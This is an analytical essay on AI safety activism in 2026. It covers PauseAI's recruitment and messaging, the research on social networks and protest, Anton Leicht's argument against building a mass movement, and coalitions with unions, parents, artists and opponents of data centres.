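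A combined message might avoid the choice. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who rated each message on a dial as they heard it. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one message worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack, and ended with future catastrophe. The attack helped connect the present problems to the future ones because it had really happened and resembled the larger danger. But the groups were responding favourably to "safety guardrails", which almost anyone can support, and turning a dial takes even less effort than answering a survey.

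There is also little evidence that talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The general public may not be the best audience for an extinction message. The British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement, by contrast, had time for a briefing and could question an expert.

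Of these tests, only Social Change Lab's petition measured something people did. A stricter version would send participants to the campaign's own website and count only those who finished signing with their name and email address. A trial on people who had not agreed to take part in a study would be better still. The behavioural scientist Ganga Shreedhar led such a trial with the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to LSE, the London university where she works. It randomised recruitment messages and reached over 350,000 Facebook users. An AI safety group could test two advertisements for a local meeting in the same way, then count who came.

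### What Freedom Summer showed about friends

A message gets people interested, but whether they turn up often depends on who else is going. The best-known evidence comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights project that brought hundreds of volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was extremely dangerous. Just as the project was starting, segregationists murdered three of its workers, James Chaney, Andrew Goodman and Michael Schwerner.

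The sociologist Doug McAdam later found the volunteers' application forms. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) he compared 720 people who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew after the organisers had accepted them. Both groups had filled in a long form and offered to spend the summer there, so the comparison leaves out people who merely sympathised.

The two groups held similar beliefs, and those who withdrew wrote about the project's goals with as much conviction as those who went. The participants, however, belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and were much more likely to have close friends who were going. McAdam could trace these friendships because the form had asked applicants to list people to keep informed about their summer.

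The explanation is plausible but unproven, because McAdam could not assign friends at random. A student with a friend on the same bus has company and someone to reassure her parents, and would have to explain herself if she dropped out. But students with activist friends may also have been more determined to begin with, in ways a form would not show.

The risks in Mississippi were also far greater than those of a lawful march in London, so friendship may matter less in drawing people to a first PauseAI meeting. It probably matters more for the blockades and hunger strikes, and for MIRI's proposed march on Washington, which would mean a long journey for many people.

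### Why some actions need more than one friend

Information can spread through a single contact, such as a friend who sends a link about the Hugging Face attack. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy called a behaviour a complex contagion if people usually take it up only after several of their contacts have done so. They argued that people wait because a second person makes an unusual claim more credible and an unusual act more respectable, and because some acts, such as marching, are worth more when others join in.

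Suppose a viral video persuades twenty people to join a march, and everyone else will join only if they know two marchers. The twenty live in different towns, and each of their friends knows only one marcher, so nobody else joins. If the twenty had all lived in one town, many of their friends would have known two or three marchers and joined too. Those friends would then have counted towards the two marchers that other people needed to know.

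Centola tested the idea in an experiment published in 2010. He placed 1,528 people in online networks and gave each of them a fixed set of "health buddies". In half the networks the buddies tended to know one another, and in the other half he connected people at random. Participants received a message whenever a buddy joined a health forum. About 54 per cent of people in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. Joining a forum is a small step, and people would probably need more encouragement to join a protest.

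Centola's result favours local groups over broad publicity. PauseAI's German organisers are creating the necessary clusters by starting groups city by city. The result also supports the first piece of advice from 80,000 Hours, which is to talk openly about AI risk with friends, family and colleagues. But a tightly knit community can have trouble recruiting outsiders if its members mostly know one another. Effective altruists can easily persuade one another to march and still have few friends among the nurses or electricians the movement wants to reach.

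### The sign-up surges of 2026

A sudden event can draw many new people to an issue within days or weeks. Organisers call this a trigger event, and PauseAI had two in 2026. Its weekly sign-ups rose to about 100 after the Hugging Face attack and to 681 after Jacob Coxon's warning.

A trigger event mostly reaches people who were already uneasy. It gives them a reason to act now, and they look for a group that has something for them to do. PauseAI was well placed because it had a form to fill in and chapters in many countries. The second surge cannot be attributed to Coxon's resignation alone, because the Hugging Face attack was still recent and Fournes was telling supporters that month to drop everything.

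The larger surge followed a plain extinction warning, the kind of message that came last in both experiments. The results are compatible, because the experiments measured how messages moved people on average, while PauseAI needed only 681 of the millions of people who may have heard the news. Coxon's warning also had an advantage over an anonymous sentence in a survey, since he knew the industry from inside and had just given up his job. The average response may be the wrong measure for a group that wants committed organisers, but it matters much more to anyone who wants AI to be an issue that decides elections.

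No public figure exists for how many of the 681 stayed. If one in twenty became active, PauseAI gained 34 people, and if one in five did, it gained 136. Even the lower number is more than a small chapter has. The fall in turnout at the San Francisco marches is weak evidence of how many stayed, because another group organised the marches and most of PauseAI's new volunteers probably lived elsewhere.

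PauseAI could find out by recording how many new volunteers attend something within a month and how many come back within three. To learn what keeps them, it could randomly assign half the sign-ups in the next surge to get a phone call from someone in the nearest group, and send the rest the usual email. With a few hundred people in each half, a large difference in attendance would be easy to see. The calls would take scarce organisers away from other work, but volunteers in 17 countries could manage 340 calls.

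## Should AI safety seek a mass following?

PauseAI's leaders believe that experts will not win a pause without a large movement of organised voters behind them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, believes that trying to build such a movement would make catastrophe harder to prevent. He accepts that governments need better policy on the risks, but disagrees with PauseAI about how politicians respond to such movements and how much damage a badly designed pause could do.

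### The argument for a constituency

Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI rest their case on four premises:

1. Politicians who accept the case for strong action still do not act if no voters visibly care.
2. The AI industry puts concentrated pressure on politicians, while public worry is scattered.
3. An organised constituency makes it less costly for a politician to act.
4. The constituency must exist before a sudden event makes a pause possible.

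Their real example of a persuaded politician who did not act is Saskia Bricmont, the Belgian Green MEP who agreed with PauseAI at its Brussels conference but asked for more public support. She may see a lack of public support as an obstacle, or she may find it convenient to tell campaigners so. We don't know what she would do if the letters came. She was probably friendlier than most of her colleagues, since she attended the conference, and PauseAI is the only source for what she said. She also had little power to act alone, because the European Commission proposes EU laws and the Parliament amends them.

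ControlAI won the support of more than a hundred British lawmakers, mostly through briefings, which is a partial counterexample to PauseAI's premise. But the lawmakers only had to sign a statement, and the premise is more plausible for actions that would bring them into conflict with the industry.

A harder case arose in mid-2026, when a US export control left Anthropic's model Fable unavailable in every market, according to Leicht's account to 80,000 Hours. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out to da Rui and Fournes that no visible constituency had pushed for this. Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say politicians never act without one. He argued more narrowly that they will not agree to a binding, lasting, international pause without one, and that a president can reverse a predecessor's overnight decision just as quickly. This claim is more credible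 but harder to test, because no government has tried to negotiate such a pause.

The economist Mancur Olson set out the premise about concentrated pressure in 1965. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety law would cost five companies $1 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $10 billion, twice what the companies would lose. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone will give up an evening for $100 that they would get anyway if others did the work. A founder of PauseAI Australia saw the result at his first meeting with a politician's staff, who told him that no constituent had ever raised AI. He found this hard to believe, because surveys showed that four-fifths of people were worried about it.

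Organising is supposed to make it less risky for a politician to warn about superintelligence. Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares the politician to a fund manager. Clients forgive a manager who loses money when the whole market falls, but they leave one who loses it on a bet that nobody else made. A politician who warns about superintelligence alone is making that kind of bet, but with a visible constituency behind her she would not be alone.

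Some evidence suggests that voters can sway even a politician hostile to AI regulation. In December 2025, Donald Trump used an executive order to try to stop states from regulating AI. By March 2026, with the midterms approaching, he was embracing some regulation, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. But his concessions were on child safety and electricity prices, which voters already complained about, so they aren't evidence that he would have made concessions on extinction risk.

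The premise about timing comes from the organisers Mark and Paul Engler, who wrote of "moments of the whirlwind", when far more people join in than a movement's regular members could mobilise. Da Rui and Fournes think a pause needs five things: a public mandate, agreement among experts and leaders, political will in several major powers, a technical plan, and people ready to turn a sudden event into political action. They offer to help build the mandate, the political will and the readiness to act, and mostly leave the agreement and the technical plan to others.

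When the Hugging Face attack happened, PauseAI was ready to take in new volunteers, but Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory safety tests before any group could have organised much. The attack supports the claim that a group should prepare for new volunteers, but it provides less evidence on whether those volunteers can turn a politician's first reaction into law.

### Leicht's case against building a movement

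Leicht published *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He objected to safety groups and their donors setting out to create a movement, but not to people becoming worried on their own.

His first worry is that a mass movement's founders would lose control of its message. He doubts that arguments about losing control of AI can attract enough people, so organisers would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those concerns are easier to explain and give members more obvious things to do, and they could soon determine the movement's direction.

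He also thinks a movement would get stuck on unworkable demands, because the best policy will keep changing as the technology does. Leicht gives the example of a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations used to train a model, which he says would be nearly useless as a basis for policy by 2025. Experts can quickly drop such a demand, but members who have marched for it may see the change as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling.

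Leicht's third concern is credibility. A legislator who sees 5,000 protesters cares less about their votes than about the many more people who may agree with them. If donors recruited the protesters, the protest is much weaker evidence of what other people think. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht attributes this partly to opposition that looked genuine, channelled by figures such as Steve Bannon. He adds that PauseAI's part in the campaign was too small for the moratorium's supporters to dismiss the opposition as manufactured.

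Finally, he expects the public to blame expert groups for whatever protesters do. He reads research on radical flanks, the more extreme parts of movements, as suggesting that moderates benefit from them only when people can tell the two apart. He thinks people could not tell them apart in AI safety, where the same donors often fund both. Staff who move between protest groups and think tanks would make it even harder.

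### Can PauseAI keep its message and its demand?

PauseAI's leaders expected some of these problems. They list five ways their movement could fail, with a warning sign and a safeguard for each.

| What could go wrong | Warning sign | PauseAI's safeguard | Can PauseAI reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think a pause means that China wins | Others quote PauseAI's materials to justify the race | Demand a binding treaty, never a pause by one side; organise in Asia | Yes |
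| People see PauseAI as hostile to technology | Supporters describe themselves that way | Offer a positive message; keep away from general anti-AI feeling | Yes, but slowly |
| Newcomers or outsiders pull the movement off course | Chapters' messages diverge from the core values | The charter, code of conduct and revocable brand licence | Yes |
| People associate PauseAI with violence | A faction under its banner, or close to it, advocates violence | Insist on nonviolence; disown the faction publicly | Only if PauseAI acts fast |
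| PauseAI takes money from better projects | Its donors would otherwise have funded them | Find new donors; shrink or merge if necessary | Yes |

The licence lets PauseAI discipline a chapter that breaks its rules, but it doesn't bind the public or the politicians who respond to public opinion, and Leicht worries more about them. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on building data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its profits and protect people from higher electricity bills. Sanders talked at length about extinction when he announced it. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs, and calls safety campaigners a "very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

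The message can also drift without a takeover. A supporter who attended the February march in London complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned extinction. He also disputed da Rui and Fournes' account of the discussion afterwards, in which people worried about present harms came to support a pause. He remembered tables of about eight people listing their concerns, and did not think anyone had changed their mind. He said that before the march began, the organisers had already agreed on the demand for a pause. This is only one person's memory of a large room, but the claim that a broad crowd will come to share PauseAI's aim now depends on two conflicting recollections.

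The best reply to Leicht is that the public is turning against AI whatever safety groups do. Fortune (2026) reports that three pollsters found opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and the Economist/YouGov found opposition to a local data centre at 71 per cent or higher. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that safety advocates should join the backlash and try to steer it.

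Leicht agreed that an anti-AI movement would arise whether or not safety advocates built one. But he argued that advocates might be strong enough to make a pause popular but too weak to decide what kind of pause legislators passed, and could damage their own cause by trying. His concession weakens his original advice, because refusing to build a movement will not prevent one. He still has reason to doubt that advocates could control what a movement achieves, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill gives that doubt some support.

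PauseAI has a better answer on changing demands. Its call to halt training of the most capable systems does not specify a number of operations, so supporters would not need to march for a new threshold each year; policy groups would set it. Fournes adds that a precise demand is harder for opponents to take over. If a company proposes a weak law and calls it a victory for the movement, members can see that training has not been paused.

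But the same precision would make it hard for PauseAI to change its demand. If its leaders found a better policy, they would have to explain it to thousands of people who had joined to demand a pause. PauseAI has never had to do this, so nobody knows whether its members would accept the change.

### Would a crowd discredit the experts?

PauseAI's list of failures includes violence but not the suspicion that donors manufactured the movement. Its leaders could reasonably reply that they state their aim openly and that opponents will make the accusation anyway, as David Sacks already has. But the accusation does more harm if it is partly true. The Future of Life Institute has funded PauseAI while running its own campaign for a ban on superintelligence, the kind of link Leicht had in mind.

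Fournes says that some experts, such as Yoshua Bengio, deliberately avoid close association with PauseAI to protect their position in the middle. ControlAI, by contrast, works closely with PauseAI's German chapter, and both attended an event at the Bundestag in mid-2026. If Leicht is right, an embarrassing protest would make German politicians less willing to meet either group.

So far there is little sign of such damage. After the attacks on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) predicted that AI politics would get nastier. Safety groups were easy to blame, yet more than 70 British MPs and peers supported ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence that September. This was a much easier test than an attack by a PauseAI volunteer would be, because the attacks took place in San Francisco, far from Britain, and PauseAI condemned them at once.

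Leicht added another objection in *Press Play To Continue* (2026). A radical demand can help moderates who want a milder version of the same thing, but he could find no such moderates in Congress. Democratic senators such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole idea of the data-centre ban. Events have since weakened this point. By the end of November, three AI chief executives had called for "pacing" development, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had proposed independent checks on developers. These are milder responses to a similar worry, though no one has shown that the demand for a pause led to them.

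### Leicht's alternative

Leicht would rather have many small groups, each speaking for people with a particular interest in AI. He names unions, on work, and artists, on copyright, as possible partners. His model is Encode, which combined its appeal to young people with support for laws against sexual images of children. Members of such a group know what they want and can tell whether a law provides it. If the group embarrasses itself, few people will blame researchers who study loss of control.

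But groups with narrow concerns may win only narrow laws. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* warns that if Congress passed a bill on chatbots, politicians could say they had acted and leave harder questions, including extinction, unresolved. Leicht himself argued that a politician has little reason to pass a useful safety law if the public is demanding something else. The same is true when the demand comes from artists worried about copyright.

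His plan could also strengthen the suspicion that support is manufactured. He sees an advantage in groups that outsiders do not identify as mainly about AI safety. If safety donors created such groups, a reporter who found the payments would have a bigger story than one who reported PauseAI's openly stated goal. The plan works best with groups that already exist and have their own reasons to care. Encode's work on SB 1047 shows that such a group can also address larger risks from AI.

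For policy, Leicht proposes starting with transparency and whistleblower protection, then building a supervised market for independent audits, and using what the auditors learn to design further rules. Burnham's proposals resemble the beginning of this plan, and Downing Street's account of what prompted them is good evidence for the inside game. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what happens if the auditors find a system too dangerous to continue. So far, Leicht's plan offers only unspecified "surgical" interventions for that case. A government that then wanted to stop a company would need the political support that PauseAI is trying to build.

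### Is there enough time?

Mass movements usually take decades. Transformer notes that British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787 and won a ban on the slave trade in 1807. That pace would be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years. Da Rui and Fournes hope to reach critical mass in two to three years. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that ten times the funding would produce a large and effective movement in less than two years.

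They expect growth to compound, because each organiser trains others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that PauseAI had 2,000 active members and needed about a million. That would take nine doublings, which is 27 months if membership doubled every three months, four and a half years if it doubled every six months, and nine years if it doubled every year.

No public evidence suggests steady growth at the fastest of these rates. Volunteer applications were running at about 200 a month in mid-2026, and later growth came in bursts after alarming news. PauseAI's theory requires only enough organisers to receive people when something happens, not a million members in advance. But its leaders admitted that newcomers were already arriving faster than they could take them in.

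PauseAI's shortage of money makes the timetable more doubtful. In mid-2026 it had enough to last until October, and a donation was then expected to fund about two more months. Its leaders said they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. AI companies spend far more than that on elections, so the time objection is partly about funding. The objection also applies to Leicht's own plan, which he expects to take "months to years".

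### Can voters in democracies restrain China?

Letters to European politicians cannot directly stop China from training models, but PauseAI argues that voters can push their own governments to negotiate a treaty that would restrain China through inspections and penalties. PauseAI does not ask any country to pause alone.

Da Rui and Fournes argue that Chinese leaders have their own reasons to agree to a treaty. The Communist Party called for systems to oversee AI safety in 2024. A Chinese framework published in 2025 added loss of control to its list of risks, and leading Chinese scientists have signed international warnings. As evidence against their argument, they cite reports that Beijing was preparing a $295 billion plan for a network of data centres. This evidence suggests that the Chinese government might discuss a treaty, but it doesn't show that it would let foreign inspectors into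 those data centres.

PauseAI is also badly placed to influence the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. It has no organised presence in Asia, and the American group that shares its name is separate. One potential donor guessed that advocacy in a country like Australia was a third as likely to produce a treaty as advocacy in the United States, but admitted he had no evidence for this. An Australian volunteer replied that countries outside the rivalry, such as Indonesia and Singapore, could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender. Burnham plans to put control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency, which could provide a forum for such proposals, but China has not yet made any commitment.

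Leicht's more serious point is that a pause in America alone would be worse than no pause. Congress could pass one in months, while a treaty with inspections would probably take years, so politicians facing an election would take the quick victory. Chips, money and researchers would then move abroad, and AI development would continue in places where Western voters had less influence.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill tries to prevent this by banning exports of advanced AI chips to countries without similar protections. Leicht replies that supply chains would move over time and that chips already abroad could be pooled. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* predicts that American security officials would resist a pause by the US alone, and that the president would veto it or seek an international one. But campaigners would then need enough power to get a pause through Congress, while still relying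 on officials to delay it until other countries joined.

This is Leicht's best argument, and PauseAI's insistence on a treaty does not fully answer it, because a group cannot control what legislators pass in response to its demands. The danger is not immediate, though, because Transformer gave the data-centre bill almost no chance of becoming law.

### Which disputes could evidence settle?

Several of these disagreements are about how people behave, and researchers could test them fairly cheaply. PauseAI could ask supporters to write to a randomly chosen half of a list of similar legislators, then compare what the two halves do over the next year. The result would be far better evidence on the constituency argument than Bricmont's remark. To test Leicht's fear about manufactured support, researchers could show legislative staff the same letter with and without a note about who funded the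 campaign. A yearly survey of PauseAI's members would show whether newcomers come to care about extinction or persuade longer-standing members to care about something else.

Other disagreements would survive all of these tests. Suppose Leicht and a PauseAI volunteer agree that a campaign has a 10 per cent chance of producing a good treaty and a 20 per cent chance of producing an American pause that other countries ignore. Otherwise nothing changes. They could still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is in each case. (All the numbers are invented.)

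| Result of the campaign | Chance of that result | Risk of catastrophe, for a sceptic like Leicht | Risk of catastrophe, for the volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| A treaty-based pause | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| The United States pauses alone | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Average risk with the campaign | | 11.5% | 56% |

The sceptic and the volunteer expect the same political results from a campaign, but the sceptic puts the risk without one at 10 per cent and the volunteer puts it at 60. The campaign therefore makes things slightly worse by the sceptic's estimates and better by the volunteer's. The sceptic thinks it matters a great deal which country leads, whereas the volunteer thinks the race will probably end in extinction whoever wins, so a failed American pause would do little harm.

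Views on mass organising also depend on how soon people expect dangerous systems. Someone who expects them in fifteen years has time to train organisers who then train others, while someone who expects them in two might prefer to pay for briefings to ministers. Fournes also fears there is very little time, but he chooses organising because he thinks a sudden event could bring in thousands of people within weeks.

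## Can people with different complaints about AI campaign together?

In the autumn of 2026, parents, nurses, art students and Trump supporters all protested about AI, and few of them talked about extinction. Safety campaigners had already tried several times to join forces with such groups. Gathering them for a day was easy, but it was much harder to find a demand that every partner would keep supporting once its own complaint had been resolved.

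### What the other groups want

Parents have the most specific demands. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes rallies in seven American cities that November, organised by an alliance of parents' groups that object to Google's AI in classrooms. A New York coalition wants a two-year pause on generative AI in the city's public schools while researchers work out what role it should have. Parents can also win quickly. New York had already imposed a one-year ban on generative AI for many younger pupils. Just over a week before the rallies, Google said it would turn off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on, though neither change affects how Google trains its next model.

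Artists object that companies train models on their work and then sell a substitute for it. WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026) reports that nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after it celebrated one of them with an AI-generated poster. That student, who helped organise the walkout, didn't want his image to become training data. His fellow organiser, a poet, feared the same for her poems and also complained about the drinking water that data centres use.

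Unions mostly want contracts that stop employers from replacing their members with software, and they want employers to honour those contracts. Months after a strike won nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx a contract with protections against automation, the hospital laid off 12 experienced nurses. Their union says AI software replaced them. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) describes plans to protest in response at hospitals and clinics across the country. The organisers also wanted a single-payer health system, in which the government insures everyone, so a safety group that joined them would have been campaigning for that too.

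Residents who oppose data centres worry about water, electricity bills and land, and environmental groups often help them. Near Boulder City, Nevada, the Center for Biological Diversity and local residents stalled a data centre on public land while an appeal went ahead, and the Wilderness Society wants a moratorium on all such projects on national public lands. Conservatives are increasingly receptive to these complaints. According to Boise State Public Radio's *Conservative group calls for transparency, local input on data centers* (2026), 42 per cent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that data centres were mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life, up from 24 per cent in January. Conservative populists also object to tax breaks for technology companies and to governments taking private land for these projects.

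Religious bodies seem to have organised least, though some have spoken out. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI and human dignity. Da Rui and Fournes of PauseAI count the Vatican among those questioning the race to build more powerful AI. An encyclical can make worry about AI respectable among Catholics, but someone still has to recruit them to a campaign.

### The quarrel between ethics and safety

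AI ethics researchers study harm that AI systems already do, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. They share the safety movement's distrust of AI companies, which could give the two groups a reason to campaign together. But many ethics researchers think AI safety has taken attention and money from people whom AI is hurting now.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, argue that the safety field decides whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. AI companies publish frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need new safeguards. These cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but most set no threshold for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or employment, so racism counts as "bias", a lesser problem. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that Western thought treats the white,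 middle-class man as if he were humanity in general, and on this view a campaign to save humanity can leave out most people.

Silva and Oduro also follow Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who traced the safety movement's ideas back to eugenics through effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They describe safety researchers as an insular community with overlapping funders, which developed mostly outside universities. They argue that this community's political and financial influence has drawn governments' attention away from harms that people already suffer.

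To test their argument, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences from 2020 to 2025. The share of papers on safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent, overtaking the share on ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it a central topic. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

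The growth in safety research is a more useful finding than the gap in what the two fields study, because the categories guaranteed some of that gap. Each paper could belong to only one category, and the definition of ethics included research on discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would nearly always have counted as ethics. The count also provides no direct evidence about money or about campaigners who never publish at conferences.

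Safety advocates usually reply that extinction is a bigger problem. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that he thought smarter machines replacing people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. *Whose Safety?* cites both remarks as evidence for the critique, which suggests how badly critics receive them. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is substantial has good reason to work on that first. But the same reasoning would justify postponing work on almost every other problem, and it gives a patient turned away by an algorithm no reason to join the safety campaign.

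A more conciliatory reply is that people can worry about one AI risk without worrying less about another. Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about existential risk left people just as worried about immediate harms. However, research grants and legislators' time are more limited than concern, so this doesn't answer the complaint about money.

Some critics reject the safety movement's premise. Links' *Big Tech, AI and digital liberation*, an article from the Australian left, argues that today's systems are no meaningful step towards superintelligence and that the real dangers include bias and unreliability. Some of its evidence, such as a 2025 evaluation of business projects, is too old to support many conclusions about the systems of late 2026. A reader who agreed with the article could still join a march against OpenAI, but would probably want it to achieve something different.

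### The London march

Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug, which campaigns for binding citizens' assemblies, told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the quarrel and that nobody had to choose a side. Her group and PauseAI tried to show this with the march they organised in London in February 2026.

The speakers and marchers had different concerns. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple, talked about corporate power and barely mentioned AI. Many marchers talked about data centres and water, and a picture-book maker had made a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". Global Action Plan, an environmental group, supported the march and coordinated several demonstrations against data centres that weekend.

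Maxime Fournes told the crowd that they disagreed about many things but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". That can mean halting frontier training or banning the use of illustrators' work without permission. One musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. A company could comply with such a scheme and still train a more powerful model for medical research.

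At the closing assembly, marchers discussed their fears in small groups. PauseAI's leaders and a supporter who was there disagree about whether this persuaded anyone to support a pause. Even if it did, the discussions were among volunteers and did not commit either organisation to the other's demand.

The alliance probably helped turnout. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, while a PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, predicted that the crowd would look tiny compared with later ones, but in November PauseAI UK's marches were still drawing hundreds.

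The partners have since come to disagree about tactics. In the autumn, Pull the Plug activists interrupted a technology industry dinner in a London hotel where an Nvidia executive was speaking, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. Fournes opposes this kind of direct action.

### The walkout of 20 October

According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions founded the American group Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. It demands "a say" (public decisions about how AI is used), "a stake" (an economy that benefits others besides AI companies) and "a slowdown" (a stop to systems that pose existential risks). A voter can support any one of these demands without thinking much about the others.

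Irreplaceable called on people to walk out of work and classes on 20 October and demand a freeze on AI. Its page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 22 partners, including the union National Nurses United, the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, and three safety groups: Stop the AI Race, Evitable and Humans in Control. On the page, Irreplaceable quotes AI researchers' warnings that the technology could kill everyone, then accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs, wrecking the climate and spying on communities.

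Some of the partners were already protesting for their own reasons. In August, more than 30 students protested at OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington after a training event that Sunrise helped to run, and 13 were arrested. In Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026), one student said her generation had no guarantee of jobs, clean drinking water or elections that technology companies hadn't bought.

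Turnout on 20 October was low wherever reporters counted. KQED found about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at a college north of New York City. Activists rallied in about 50 cities and campuses, although organisers had hoped for more than 100 colleges.

Nobody seems to have published a national total. If the average site drew 30 people, 1,500 took part. That would be several times as many as joined the London march, but too thinly spread for most politicians to notice. The New Haven students turned out nearly 200 people at one school the following month. They knew one another and were angry at a decision their own school had made, which gave them a considerable advantage over a new organisation making a national call.

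Congress had not agreed to a freeze by the end of November. Locally, people had filled in the demand with their own concerns:

- In Denver, an organiser called for a freeze on AI and then for a statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*.
- At Florida A&M University, students talked about surveillance and hiring software, as WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout* reports.
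- In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union asked for "Schools, not screens", in a speech quoted in Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026).

This flexibility probably helped with recruitment, but a legislator who asked the protesters what to do first could have got three different answers.

Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* schedules the writing of a shared federal agenda for 2027, when the group intends to bring unions, parents, faith leaders and climate organisations together to draft it. The group wants binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. Most of the partners can wait that long, but safety campaigners who expect superintelligence before 2030 have much more reason to settle the agenda's wording now.

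Critics also questioned whether the walkout was a grassroots protest. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reports that Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week and did not name its donors. One of its strategists, Jeremy Ornstein, also works for the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship said Irreplaceable originated at the center. Protos is hostile to effective altruism, and National Nurses United has a large membership that safety donors did not create. But if safety advocates did set up the coalition, its partners ought to know, because they would share the embarrassment if their members first heard about it from an opponent.

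### Humans First

The Center for AI Safety appears to have helped start a group on the right as well. *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) relays reports by Fox News and NBC that Humans First launched as a bipartisan group and that the centre provided its first staff and a start-up loan. Curtis writes for the conservative site Townhall and wanted to show that the group was a left-wing front, so she stressed its left-wing local organisers and small crowds.

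By the autumn, Humans First called itself a grassroots conservative organisation. Its leader was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement of the Obama years. The group may have lost some progressives in the change, but Republican voters and officials are probably more receptive to complaints about technology companies from someone like Kremer than from a politically mixed alliance.

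Its "Data Center Revolt" bus left Texas on 12 September. Over five weeks it covered more than 8,000 miles and made over 35 stops, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. It finished in San Francisco, outside the offices of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *Sitting RNC member breaks with Trump on data centers*, Talcott (2026) expected the tour to complicate tight races for Republican candidates, because Trump strongly supports the industry.

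Humans First's 13-point charter calls for local control over data centres and opposes their use for unconstitutional surveillance. Kremer also has a religious objection that few in AI safety would share. At a panel in Berkeley, she rejected the idea that AI systems could ever have souls or consciousness.

The group asks for less than the name of its tour suggests. In Brigham City, Utah, near the site of a proposed data centre, its adviser Kylie Kremer said, "we're not even anti-data center". KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City* reports that the campaigners wanted more public involvement and guardrails on the technology, not a freeze on AI or a halt to all data centres. The chief executive of the company behind the project replied that he agreed public sentiment mattered, which did not require him to give anything up, as granting the county a veto might have.

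Humans First and Irreplaceable therefore have many of the same opponents but incompatible demands. They could still work together to block a proposal they both oppose. In 2025, when Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI, a conservative could object to federal overreach and a progressive to corporate power, and both would want Congress to vote no. Groups that want to pass a new law together also have to agree on what it should do.

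### Would a data-centre moratorium hold a coalition together?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for cases in which people accept the same result for different reasons. A resident worried about her well and a researcher worried about extinction can both vote to stop a data centre without persuading each other. Their agreement lasts until someone can satisfy one of them separately, which a developer has a strong incentive to try.

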